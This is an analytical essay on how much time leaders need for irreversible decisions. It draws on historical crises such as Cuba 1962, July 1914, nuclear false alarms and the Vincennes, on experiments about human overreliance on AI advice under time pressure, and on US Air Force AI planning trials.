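The president and his analysts missed the most dangerous fact, which was that Soviet forces already had 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba. Americans learned this only 30 years later, according to an account in Time. On 27 October, when the Joint Chiefs recommended attacking within 36 hours, the CIA still estimated that no warheads had arrived. The blockade worked out well partly because the president could reverse it, which protected him against this undetected mistake.

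The delay also had drawbacks. By Friday analysts had judged that two of the sites were operational, so by the rule McNamara had set on Tuesday, the time for a safe strike had passed before the president decided. Taylor told him on Saturday that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them.

The president had those days for several reasons. Alexander George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, stresses that the U-2 found the missiles before they were ready. McNamara guessed that the discovery could be kept secret for about a week. Staff work was also slow. On Tuesday evening McNamara said that the president could wait until Friday to decide on a Saturday strike, because planners would spend Thursday and Friday turning new photographs into instructions for pilots. The military could have attacked within hours if necessary, but commanders preferred to wait. In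 the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, software gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. With similar tools, Kennedy might have had a finished strike plan on Tuesday night, while he still favoured a strike.

### Whether less time would have meant bombing

George quotes President Kennedy as saying that if they had had to act in the first 24 hours of the Cuban missile crisis, they would not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". Robert Kennedy wrote that a decision in 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. His papers, described in the Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, show that he had no doubt the president would have ordered an air strike if forced to choose within 48 hours, and they include a draft speech announcing one.

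The tapes confirm the brothers' memory of the first day. But they can't show what the president would have done under a real deadline, and both men had reasons to praise a process they had run. The draft speech is weaker evidence than it looks because the staff were preparing for both outcomes.

Historians are more critical of Robert Kennedy's account of himself. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces his reputation as the unwavering leader of the blockade's supporters to *Thirteen Days*, which the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, helped compile. On the Friday, he argued that it would be better for the next generation to face the Soviet threat now than later. History News Network quotes him urging the president on 25 October to revive the bombing option to avoid looking weak.

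Naftali and Zelikow place Kennedy's choice midway between the advisers who favored an air strike and those who favored a blockade. McNamara wanted a blockade that would open negotiations, but Kennedy's came with a demand that the missiles be removed, and he kept bombers ready. The decision mostly gave him more time, and he delayed again a week later. After a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on 27 October, nearly all the advisers at first agreed to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. According to his brother, Kennedy asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident, and put the attack off. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles.

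### July 1914

European leaders had more days in the summer of 1914 than Kennedy did, but they divided the time badly. Austria-Hungary took nearly four weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to prepare an ultimatum, then gave Serbia 48 hours to answer it. Serbia accepted most of the demands on 25 July. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read the reply on the morning of 28 July and wrote that it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war that day.

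Tsar Nicholas II of Russia also hesitated. He cancelled a general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, after a telegram from Wilhelm, but his ministers and generals talked him into restoring it the following afternoon. Among other things, they argued that a partial mobilisation would wreck the timetable for a full one. Germany then gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Leaders in 1914 had second thoughts, as Kennedy's advisers did, but by then the armies' schedules left almost no time to act on them.

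The political scientist Ole Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, studied this pressure by coding the statements in top-level messages between the governments. He expected leaders under rising stress to treat time as more important and care more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also compared how they saw their own options with how they saw their allies' and enemies', and examined how the flow of messages changed.

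The messages broadly fitted his expectations. As war approached, leaders mentioned time more often. They described their own side as having little choice, while assuming that their enemies were free to stop. This is dangerous because each government then waits for the other to give way. The evidence has two weaknesses. Deadlines really were getting closer, so some of what looks like an effect of stress was an accurate recognition of how little time remained. Diplomats also write partly to justify themselves, so a government that says it has no choice may only be preparing an excuse.

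### Minutes to judge a nuclear warning

Nuclear warning systems leave far less time. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Eight minutes later, according to records published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that operators saw the pattern they would expect from an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The pattern also appeared at more than one command post, which seemed to rule out a local fault.

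At three in the morning, a military assistant called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account, in which the assistant reported about 250 missiles. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives the number as 2,200. It says Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning system.

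Brzezinski seems to have believed the report, although people often tell this story as one of human doubt correcting a machine's error. Staff found the error by checking other sensors, which showed no missiles, and they finished barely in time. After three more incidents the following May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either, though it could not yet have detected them. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov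 later said his chance of being right had been about even. He had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him might also have questioned the warning, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

In both alarms, the decisive fact already existed, so better software might have helped people find it sooner. But participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites might make accidental error more likely. The 1979 alarm suggests one way this could happen, because several command posts received the same false picture and seemed to confirm one another.

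### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The paper treats the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

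The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more complicated account. Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian transponder code soon after take-off. But an operator had also picked up a military code from a plane on the ground at the same Iranian airport and mistakenly attached it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the military code, knowing that Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds. To check, he had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor reported that there was none, partly because the room was dark, the schedule used a different time zone and the flight was late. The captain, who was fighting Iranian boats, then heard that an F-14 fighter had taken off.

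Aegis had the right clue, but the claim that it had identified the airliner and the crew simply overruled it is too generous to the system. Its records did contradict the crew on other points. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, summarising press reports of the inquiry, said that the radar had worked properly and that the airliner was climbing, though the crew thought it was descending. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) considered that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

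The computer may have added to the confusion. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the track numbers it assigned to the airliner and another aircraft were switched. If so, someone who asked for the airliner's height could have received the other aircraft's height instead.

The Petrov and Vincennes cases are hard to reduce to one rule, because Petrov was right to distrust his system, whereas the Vincennes crew would have done better to look at theirs again. The crew also checked the flight schedule themselves, but that check failed. More time would probably have helped them, because the airliner would have kept climbing on its normal route, but the captain believed that every minute brought an attacker closer. The commander of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in a gun battle, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

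### Two hours in a boardroom

Company directors rarely face such pressure, but they can also decide in a hurry. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, called a board meeting and announced that he had found a buyer for the company. The directors had not known he was looking for one, and the buyer had demanded an answer that weekend. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* recounts that the directors approved the sale after two hours, relying only on Van Gorkom's description of it.

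Shareholders sued, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors personally liable for gross negligence. American courts usually leave business decisions alone under the "business judgment rule", which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith. The majority found that these directors had not informed themselves, so the presumption did not protect them.

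The court was judging how the directors decided, not whether they got a bad price. Mitchell (2023) notes that they approved the agreement "sight unseen" and that it paid shareholders almost 50% more than the market price. A careful board might have accepted the same offer or found that the company was worth more.

The two-hour decision was also less final than it appears. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* explains that a public company needs its shareholders' approval for a merger. This usually takes several months after signing, and other buyers may appear in that time. Another buyer came forward for Trans Union but soon withdrew, and the shareholders approved the original sale. The judges did not accept that these later steps excused the board's conduct at the meeting. A long wait after a decision is a poor substitute for examining it beforehand if the people who vote know only what the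 board tells them.

The ruling did not deter haste for long. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay damages for a careless decision. Insurance rates for directors soared, and the state legislature soon allowed companies to waive such damages in their charters, which most now do. Even without a waiver, a court today would be unlikely to hold directors liable on the same facts.

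### Long deliberation that did not help

Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, his worst foreign policy decision, after more than a year of staff work. The CIA began planning the invasion by Cuban exiles in March 1960, under President Eisenhower. The exiles landed in April 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them in three days. In the missile crisis transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, General Maxwell Taylor remarked that the current plan for taking the island required a quarter of a million Americans, while the earlier one had relied on 1,800 Cubans.

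Officials had time to object to the Bay of Pigs plan, but Robert Kennedy remembered virtual unanimity and wrote that any senior officials who opposed it had kept quiet. Afterwards he suggested appointing a devil's advocate whenever nobody was arguing the other side. He had also seen advisers adjust their opinions to what they thought the president wanted to hear. During the missile crisis, the president stayed away from some meetings, partly so that people would speak more freely.

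The long preparation probably made the Bay of Pigs invasion harder to cancel. By early 1961 the CIA had a trained force waiting in Guatemala, and officials worried about what the exiles would say and do if the United States sent them home. Kennedy did use the time to change the plan. In March he had the CIA move the landing to a place where it would attract less attention, but swamp surrounded the new site and left the invaders no practical way of escaping to the mountains.

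The decision to invade Iraq in March 2003 took even longer to carry out. American military planning began in late 2001. Congress authorised force in October 2002, and United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November. In hundreds of inspections over the next few months, they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Less than two weeks before the invasion, Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. The United States and its allies invaded and also found no stockpiles.

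Here delay did yield information about the disputed fact, but the leaders who wanted war gave it little weight. The overall process was slow, but some of the staff work was hurried. American intelligence agencies wrote their main estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the country had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that its government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

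### Delay that cost lives

In Rwanda, waiting was the disastrous choice. Extremists from the Hutu majority began killing Tutsi, and Hutu who opposed them, on the night of 6 April 1994. They killed at least half a million people in about 100 days. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded a small United Nations force in the country, asked for about 5,000 troops to stop the massacres. On 21 April the Security Council cut his force to 270. On 17 May it authorised 5,500, but governments were slow to provide them, and by late July Dallaire had only about a tenth of that number. The United States spent weeks negotiating with the United Nations over the lease and transport of 50 armoured vehicles.

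Leaders have reason to wait before a bombing raid because they cannot undo it. Here the same reasoning favoured sending troops sooner, because governments could have withdrawn the troops but could not bring back the people who died while they deliberated. The reasoning favours whichever option leaders can undo, which is not always doing nothing.

Scholars disagree about how many people a faster response would have saved. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2001 that the killing was so fast that even a large American intervention, ordered once the genocide was evident, would have saved about 125,000 of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi who died. Others emphasize what a few thousand soldiers already near the country could have done in the first days. Even by Kuperman's estimate, a great many people died because of the delay. Quicker staff work would have prevented only some of those deaths,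 because the main obstacle was that the governments able to send troops did not want to.

### How much the cases can prove

Historical cases are good evidence of how people use time. Kennedy's advisers changed sides, the directors of Trans Union asked too few questions, and officials before the Bay of Pigs kept their doubts to themselves. The number of days seems to matter less than whether anyone in the room is willing to argue and whether the leader can still choose differently.

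These cases are poor evidence of how much safer an extra day makes a decision, because people remember them for how they ended. If Kennedy had bombed Cuba on 20 October and Khrushchev had backed down, as Dillon thought he might, textbooks would cite the crisis as proof that acting quickly works. Few historians study hasty decisions that turned out well, or long delays in which nothing happened.

Leaders also choose, to some extent, how long to take. They may take longer when a question is hard or when they feel safe enough to wait, so slow and fast decisions differ in more than speed. Kennedy had also been humiliated at the Bay of Pigs the year before the 1962 missile crisis, which gave him reason to distrust confident advisers. Nobody can rerun the crisis with a shorter deadline, so the closest substitute is an experiment that gives similar people different amounts of time to make the same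 decision, although with much lower stakes.

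## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice under time pressure

Most early experiments on AI advice measured only how accurate people's decisions were. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) added time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their volunteers played doctors treating sick aliens and used a short list of logical rules to choose each patient's medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Some volunteers saw its advice with the question, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

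In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. When the AI's advice was wrong or second-best, people who saw it before answering gave the same answer as the AI 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that chance could explain. People also kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, so in the second experiment each of 316 people had timers for the whole session or not at all. This time, people who saw the advice first overrelied on it clearly more under time pressure (p = 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time). Under pressure, they were also faster than people who answered before seeing the advice, and about as accurate.

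That trade-off makes sense for someone with many puzzles to solve, but a president deciding on a single strike gains nothing from saving a few seconds. The lingering haste may matter more to governments, because headquarters staff who have spent a month approving AI-drafted plans in minutes may not slow down when the next decision allows more time.

### Changing when the AI arrives

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied both how much time people had and when they could use a language model. Their task was also closer to a leader's. Each of the 393 participants played a city councillor. A company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to accept or refuse the offer and explain their decision in an essay.

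Participants had seven documents, which conflicted and were not equally trustworthy. These included a government brochure on the chemical, a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. People in a pilot without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes.

The researchers loaded the documents into a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About a quarter of the participants could use it only in the first third of their time, a quarter throughout, a quarter only in the last third, and a quarter never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost a point for each invention, repetition or writing error. The average scores were:

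| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

When time was short, people who had the chatbot from the start scored highest. Both of these groups scored significantly higher than the group that got it late, but their lead of about a point over people with no AI could be due to chance. The late group got the chatbot just as they were trying to finish, and 38% of them hardly used it.

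When people had 30 minutes, the order reversed. Those who started without the chatbot scored about 5.8, whether or not they got it at the end, while those who started with it scored 4.5 or 4.7.

Zhi and colleagues do not give standardised effect sizes, but their standard errors imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. On that scale, the extra 20 minutes raised scores by 1.0 standard deviations for people without the chatbot and 1.3 for people who got it late, but by only 0.4 for people who had it throughout and 0.2 for people who had it early.

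There is strong evidence that the value of extra time depended on when people got the chatbot (p < 0.001), though this interaction accounts for a modest 5% or so of the variation in scores that other factors leave unexplained. There is weaker evidence that early access leaves people with plenty of time worse off than no AI at all. None of the 30-minute gaps between individual groups was statistically significant. Comparing the two groups that began with the chatbot, pooled together, with the two that began alone gives a gap of about 1.2 points, nearly three times its standard error. The gap is probably real, but this is a rough check after the fact.

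### Why the extra minutes did so little

People who start with a chatbot collect the obvious arguments quickly and have fewer left to find. This head start must explain part of their smaller gain, but it can't explain all of it, because they finished behind the others.

Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies to that person. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without AI produced 2.1 more such arguments, those with late access 1.8 more, those with early access 0.3 more, and those with continuous access less than 0.1 more. The logs also show that people with continuous access went back to the sources less, opening an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without AI.

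People with continuous access to AI also remembered less. After 30 minutes, they could summarise 2.0 of the seven documents from memory, compared with about 3.0 for people without AI. They were also worse at judging which sources to trust, with 34% of their ratings correct compared with 44% for people without AI.

At most 15% of any group pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Most people with early or continuous access said they used it to summarise or clarify the documents, as a careful minister might. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ with the timing of access, so they did not notice any effect. A leader who feels well prepared after reading an AI summary may therefore be a poor judge of whether more thought is needed.

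A better model would not necessarily solve this, because people with continuous access already saw more valid arguments than they used. Over 30 minutes, they saw an average of 6.7 in the chatbot's replies but used only 4.4 arguments in their essays.

The same experiment gives a reason to bring AI in at the end, once people have formed a view. People who worked alone for 30 minutes tended to argue for one side. The gap between the number of arguments they made for and against the offer averaged 4.4, compared with 3.4 for people who got the chatbot in the last ten minutes, although both groups made about the same number of arguments overall. Eight people in the late-chatbot group had argued only against the offer until they consulted the chatbot, and then each added about two arguments for accepting it.

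### A pause that begins after the paper

In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who had a chatbot for ten minutes and then 20 minutes without it scored 4.51, about one point more than people who had the chatbot throughout a ten-minute session (3.49). The same 20 extra minutes added three points for people who had never used the chatbot. The first group comes closest to leaders whose government makes them wait before an irreversible choice, starting once they have read an options paper written by AI.

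People with late access had the same two periods in the opposite order, 20 minutes alone and then ten with the chatbot, and they scored 5.77. The 1.26-point difference between the two orders is not statistically significant on its own, but it fits the larger pattern, in which time helped people most when they had started to form a view before getting one from the AI.

A waiting period that seems long enough could therefore still produce little new thinking. The earlier model of hidden flaws allowed for staff searching half as well once they trust their tools. That assumption does not look extreme, because people in this experiment who started with the chatbot got between a quarter and two-fifths of the usual benefit from extra time.

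Leaders have always read papers written by other people, and human summaries might narrow their thinking as much as AI summaries, though Zhi and colleagues did not test this. But slow staff work used to give leaders some time to think before there was a paper to read. Kennedy's advisers spent their first days arguing over photographs and rough ideas while planners were still working out the air strikes. If the finished paper arrives within an hour, leaders lose that time unless they set some aside before reading it.

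The effect could also be stronger or weaker with an options paper than with a chatbot. An options paper usually ranks the choices and recommends one, which may fix a reader's attention on that choice more firmly than a chatbot's answers to the reader's own questions would. But a good paper also sets out the objections, and a foreign minister has years of relevant knowledge, while the volunteers had no such background on the contaminated town.

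### Clinicians against the clock

Specialists also rely on AI more under time pressure, although the effect is modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in tissue images. The specialists judged 20 images without AI, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each one. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

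The researchers measured the weight each specialist gave the AI's estimate by how far they moved towards it, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. More experienced specialists gave the AI less weight, and those who felt more confident while using it gave it more.

The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), a specialist whose estimate without AI was on the correct side of a threshold used in genetic testing moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true figure instead of 19, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

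Relying on the AI also helped overall. Specialists missed the true figure by an average of 12.2 points when they were hurried and had AI, and by 13.6 when they had neither AI nor a countdown. Everyone did the AI round second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, giving more weight to AI advice is not harmful in itself, but becomes so when people cannot tell good advice from bad or when a single bad estimate leads to something they cannot undo.

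In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 emergency, surgical and critical care clinicians on 12 cases based on injured children at an American hospital. The clinicians listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases they had no AI. In others, an AI display organised the facts during the report, sometimes adding a recommendation at the end. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

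When the AI showed the clinicians facts and a recommendation, their odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, and they took no longer to decide. Showing facts alone made no clear difference.

The recommendations probably did not cause all of this improvement. The clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination. In a third of the decisions where a correct recommendation was due, they had moved on before it appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times, and switched to a wrong answer after an incorrect recommendation only twice. Even the answers they settled on before any recommendation appeared were more accurate in cases where one was due (64%) than in cases with the facts alone (55%), although the displays were the same up to that point.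 Chance or differences between the cases may explain part of the result.

Mastrianni and colleagues had no group without a time limit, so they can't say whether more time would have helped. But their experiment shows how early experts make up their minds. An emergency doctor who has decided within a minute is less likely to be swayed by AI advice, whether it is good or bad.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

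For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received sometimes incorrect advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

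Every participant had a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. The researchers also hid parts of the aircraft to make the task harder, and they did not test the effect of time separately. Their results therefore show how the two groups differed under time pressure, but cannot show how time pressure affected either group.

On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

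Undue distrust was much more common by the researchers' count. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures may be too high. The researchers say they analyzed advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials they counted are close to the total number of easier images on which cadets received any AI advice. If the count includes advice that agreed with the first answer, many of the "rejections" came from people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

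Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the two groups also took part at different times. The public did so in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar and their mistakes well known.

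### Longer thought when more is at stake

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people think harder, and therefore better, when a mistake has worse consequences. The 52 volunteers diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. An AI gave the right diagnosis for 28 of the 40 pictures. Some volunteers read that the disease was mild, and they could earn a £1.50 bonus. Others read that it was life-threatening, and they could earn £4.50 but had to be more accurate to keep it.

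The volunteers with more at stake took longer to decide when they had AI advice, but they were no more accurate. They also accepted wrong advice more often (a small to medium effect, r = 0.27). Johnson suggests that under pressure they may have doubted their own judgement and shifted some of the responsibility to the AI.

Johnson also looked at what happened when people were right at first and the AI then contradicted them. With low stakes, people who thought for longer were more likely to stick to their correct answer, and the odds rose by a factor of 3.09 with each standard deviation of extra time. Raised stakes multiplied that factor by 0.32, which leaves it at about 1, so longer thought no longer helped but did no clear harm. Johnson's conclusion that longer thought went with giving in to the AI when stakes were raised is therefore stronger than the estimates support.

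Johnson assigned the stakes at random, but people chose how long to think. They probably took longest over the pictures they found hardest, where more time might still leave them unsure, so making people wait might still work. The result does show that leaders who take a long time over a grave decision are not necessarily testing the advice.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested financial and time pressure in one study. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time. In some rounds people lost 80 cents for each mistake, and in others they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

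The threat of losing money had mixed effects. Time pressure hurt decisions most among people who also read an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could have produced one for either answer. When hurried, these people were less likely to accept good advice and less likely to resist bad advice. The 30-second limit was about as long as people took without one, but the sight of a countdown was enough to make them rush, and they took about 20 seconds.

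### Where the results conflict

Time pressure made people rely on AI more in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment and in the pathology study. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite. Whether people received the AI's advice before or after forming a view may explain much of the disagreement.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that support this explanation. In both, people with less time stayed closer to the answer that came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues had people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept the recommendation.

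Haduong and Smith's results only partly fit this. Their participants also answered before seeing the advice, so time pressure should have made them cling to their own answers. It did make some of them miss good advice, but it also made them give in to bad advice, perhaps because a fluent explanation was easier to accept than to check in a hurry.

Rastogi's finding is harder to reconcile with the main result from Zhi and colleagues. In Rastogi's experiment, more time did help people move away from what the AI had first told them. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who doubts a single predicted number can change it, but someone who has read a summary of seven documents has to notice what it left out, which may mean going back to the documents with a different question. Reading an options paper is more like reading the summary. No one has yet run both tasks with the same people and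 the same amounts of time, so this explanation remains a guess.

### From half an hour alone to days in a group

The people in these experiments all worked alone. A cabinet could do better, because a minister who distrusts the AI's briefing paper, or has not read it, may raise something the others missed. It could also do worse if everyone reads the same paper before the meeting and overlooks the same things. Who attends may also matter, because Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half.

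Zhi and colleagues gave participants no new information from outside during the 30 minutes they allowed. In a real crisis, the other government may reply during the pause, regardless of what leaders read first. The experiment is therefore evidence only about the part of a pause that leaders spend rethinking what they already have. Even for that part, what people do in 20 minutes may be a poor guide to what they would do in a week. A few nights' sleep might weaken the influence of the first paper they read, or they might spend the week defending a position they took on the first morning.

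Expertise seems to offer some protection against relying too much on AI. Experienced pathologists gave AI less weight, and cadets followed less of its bad advice than the public did. But a president is usually an expert in politics, not in reading satellite images or estimating blast damage, and might treat advice on those subjects much like an inexperienced volunteer. Johnson's volunteers risked only a few pounds, so their behaviour is also weak evidence of how people act when lives depend on the answer.

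Current models make fewer mistakes than the AI advisers in these experiments, several of which were designed to be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Leaders would get bad advice less often, but they might be worse at catching it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review which found that people fail to catch automation's mistakes more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

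Zhi and colleagues also measured how much people put into their reasoning, not whether they chose correctly. The contaminated-town case has no agreed answer, and a councillor with three good arguments may decide more wisely than one with six. When a choice is irreversible, one missed fact can matter more than everything else in the essay. Kennedy's advisers, for example, did not know that there were nuclear warheads in Cuba.

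## Planning trials and simulated crises with AI-generated options

Since mid-2025, the US Air Force has tested AI with professional operations planners in a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. For each trial, software companies and an Air Force team build tools for one part of the planning process. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then test the tools.

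### Ten options in eight seconds

The second trial, DASH-2, focused on matching weapons to targets. Staff using their usual methods drafted three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI drafted ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times as fast per option.

A general on the project told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. An officer needs more expertise to catch an error like that than an absurd one. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools, and the general expected later versions to do better.

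The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right if people's plans also failed often, but the Air Force gave no failure rate for those plans. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%, so at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations came from one fault. Ten options from the same tool may all share a mistake, so a leader shouldn't treat them as ten independent opinions when they agree.

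### What counted as viable

In September 2025, DASH-3 gave harder problems to crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. As well as planning air strikes, they had to move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. The Air Force reports in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, and that AI could produce options in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

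The Air Force has not explained in detail what counted as "viable". The software had to consider risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, so the word presumably meant that the forces could carry out the plan and that it made tactical sense. The published accounts omit how many options were scored, who scored them and whether the scorers knew which came from software. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. That leaves some doubt about whether the better tools had stopped making the kind of mistake the general described.

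Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, gave more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the 97% score had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance so its software could use them. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do that work before the software could start.

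The result is still useful, because software that stores every missile's range could stop a tired officer from proposing an impossible attack. About half of the hurried planners' options failed, which is also a reason not to idealize human staff work. But those planners had only minutes, and the trial doesn't show how they would have done with two days. In October 1962, the Joint Chiefs' staff needed several days to work out how large an attack on Cuba would have to be.

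Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, although armed forces already use other AI planning software in war.

Henley writes that the evaluators of DASH-2 wanted to know whether the tools helped operators make more effective decisions. The published results cover speed, the number of options and their validity, but not whether a commander with the AI's options chose better than one with the staff's. A plan to bomb a warehouse can be viable and still be a bad choice if the missiles are no longer there or the neighbouring state was about to back down.

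### Three hundred answers to one problem

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours. If 97% of the options for a problem were valid, 9 of the 300 would be invalid, and if 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid.

Ohlund sees an advantage in having many options. A bomber might approach a target by several routes, each with different risks and needs for refuelling or jamming, and planners can keep the alternatives open as the situation changes. This fits the earlier argument for preserving choices until more information arrives. But no commander will read 300 plans, so the software or the staff must choose a few. Whoever sets the ranking criteria makes part of the commander's decision, perhaps by giving speed more weight than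 the chance of a diplomatic reply.

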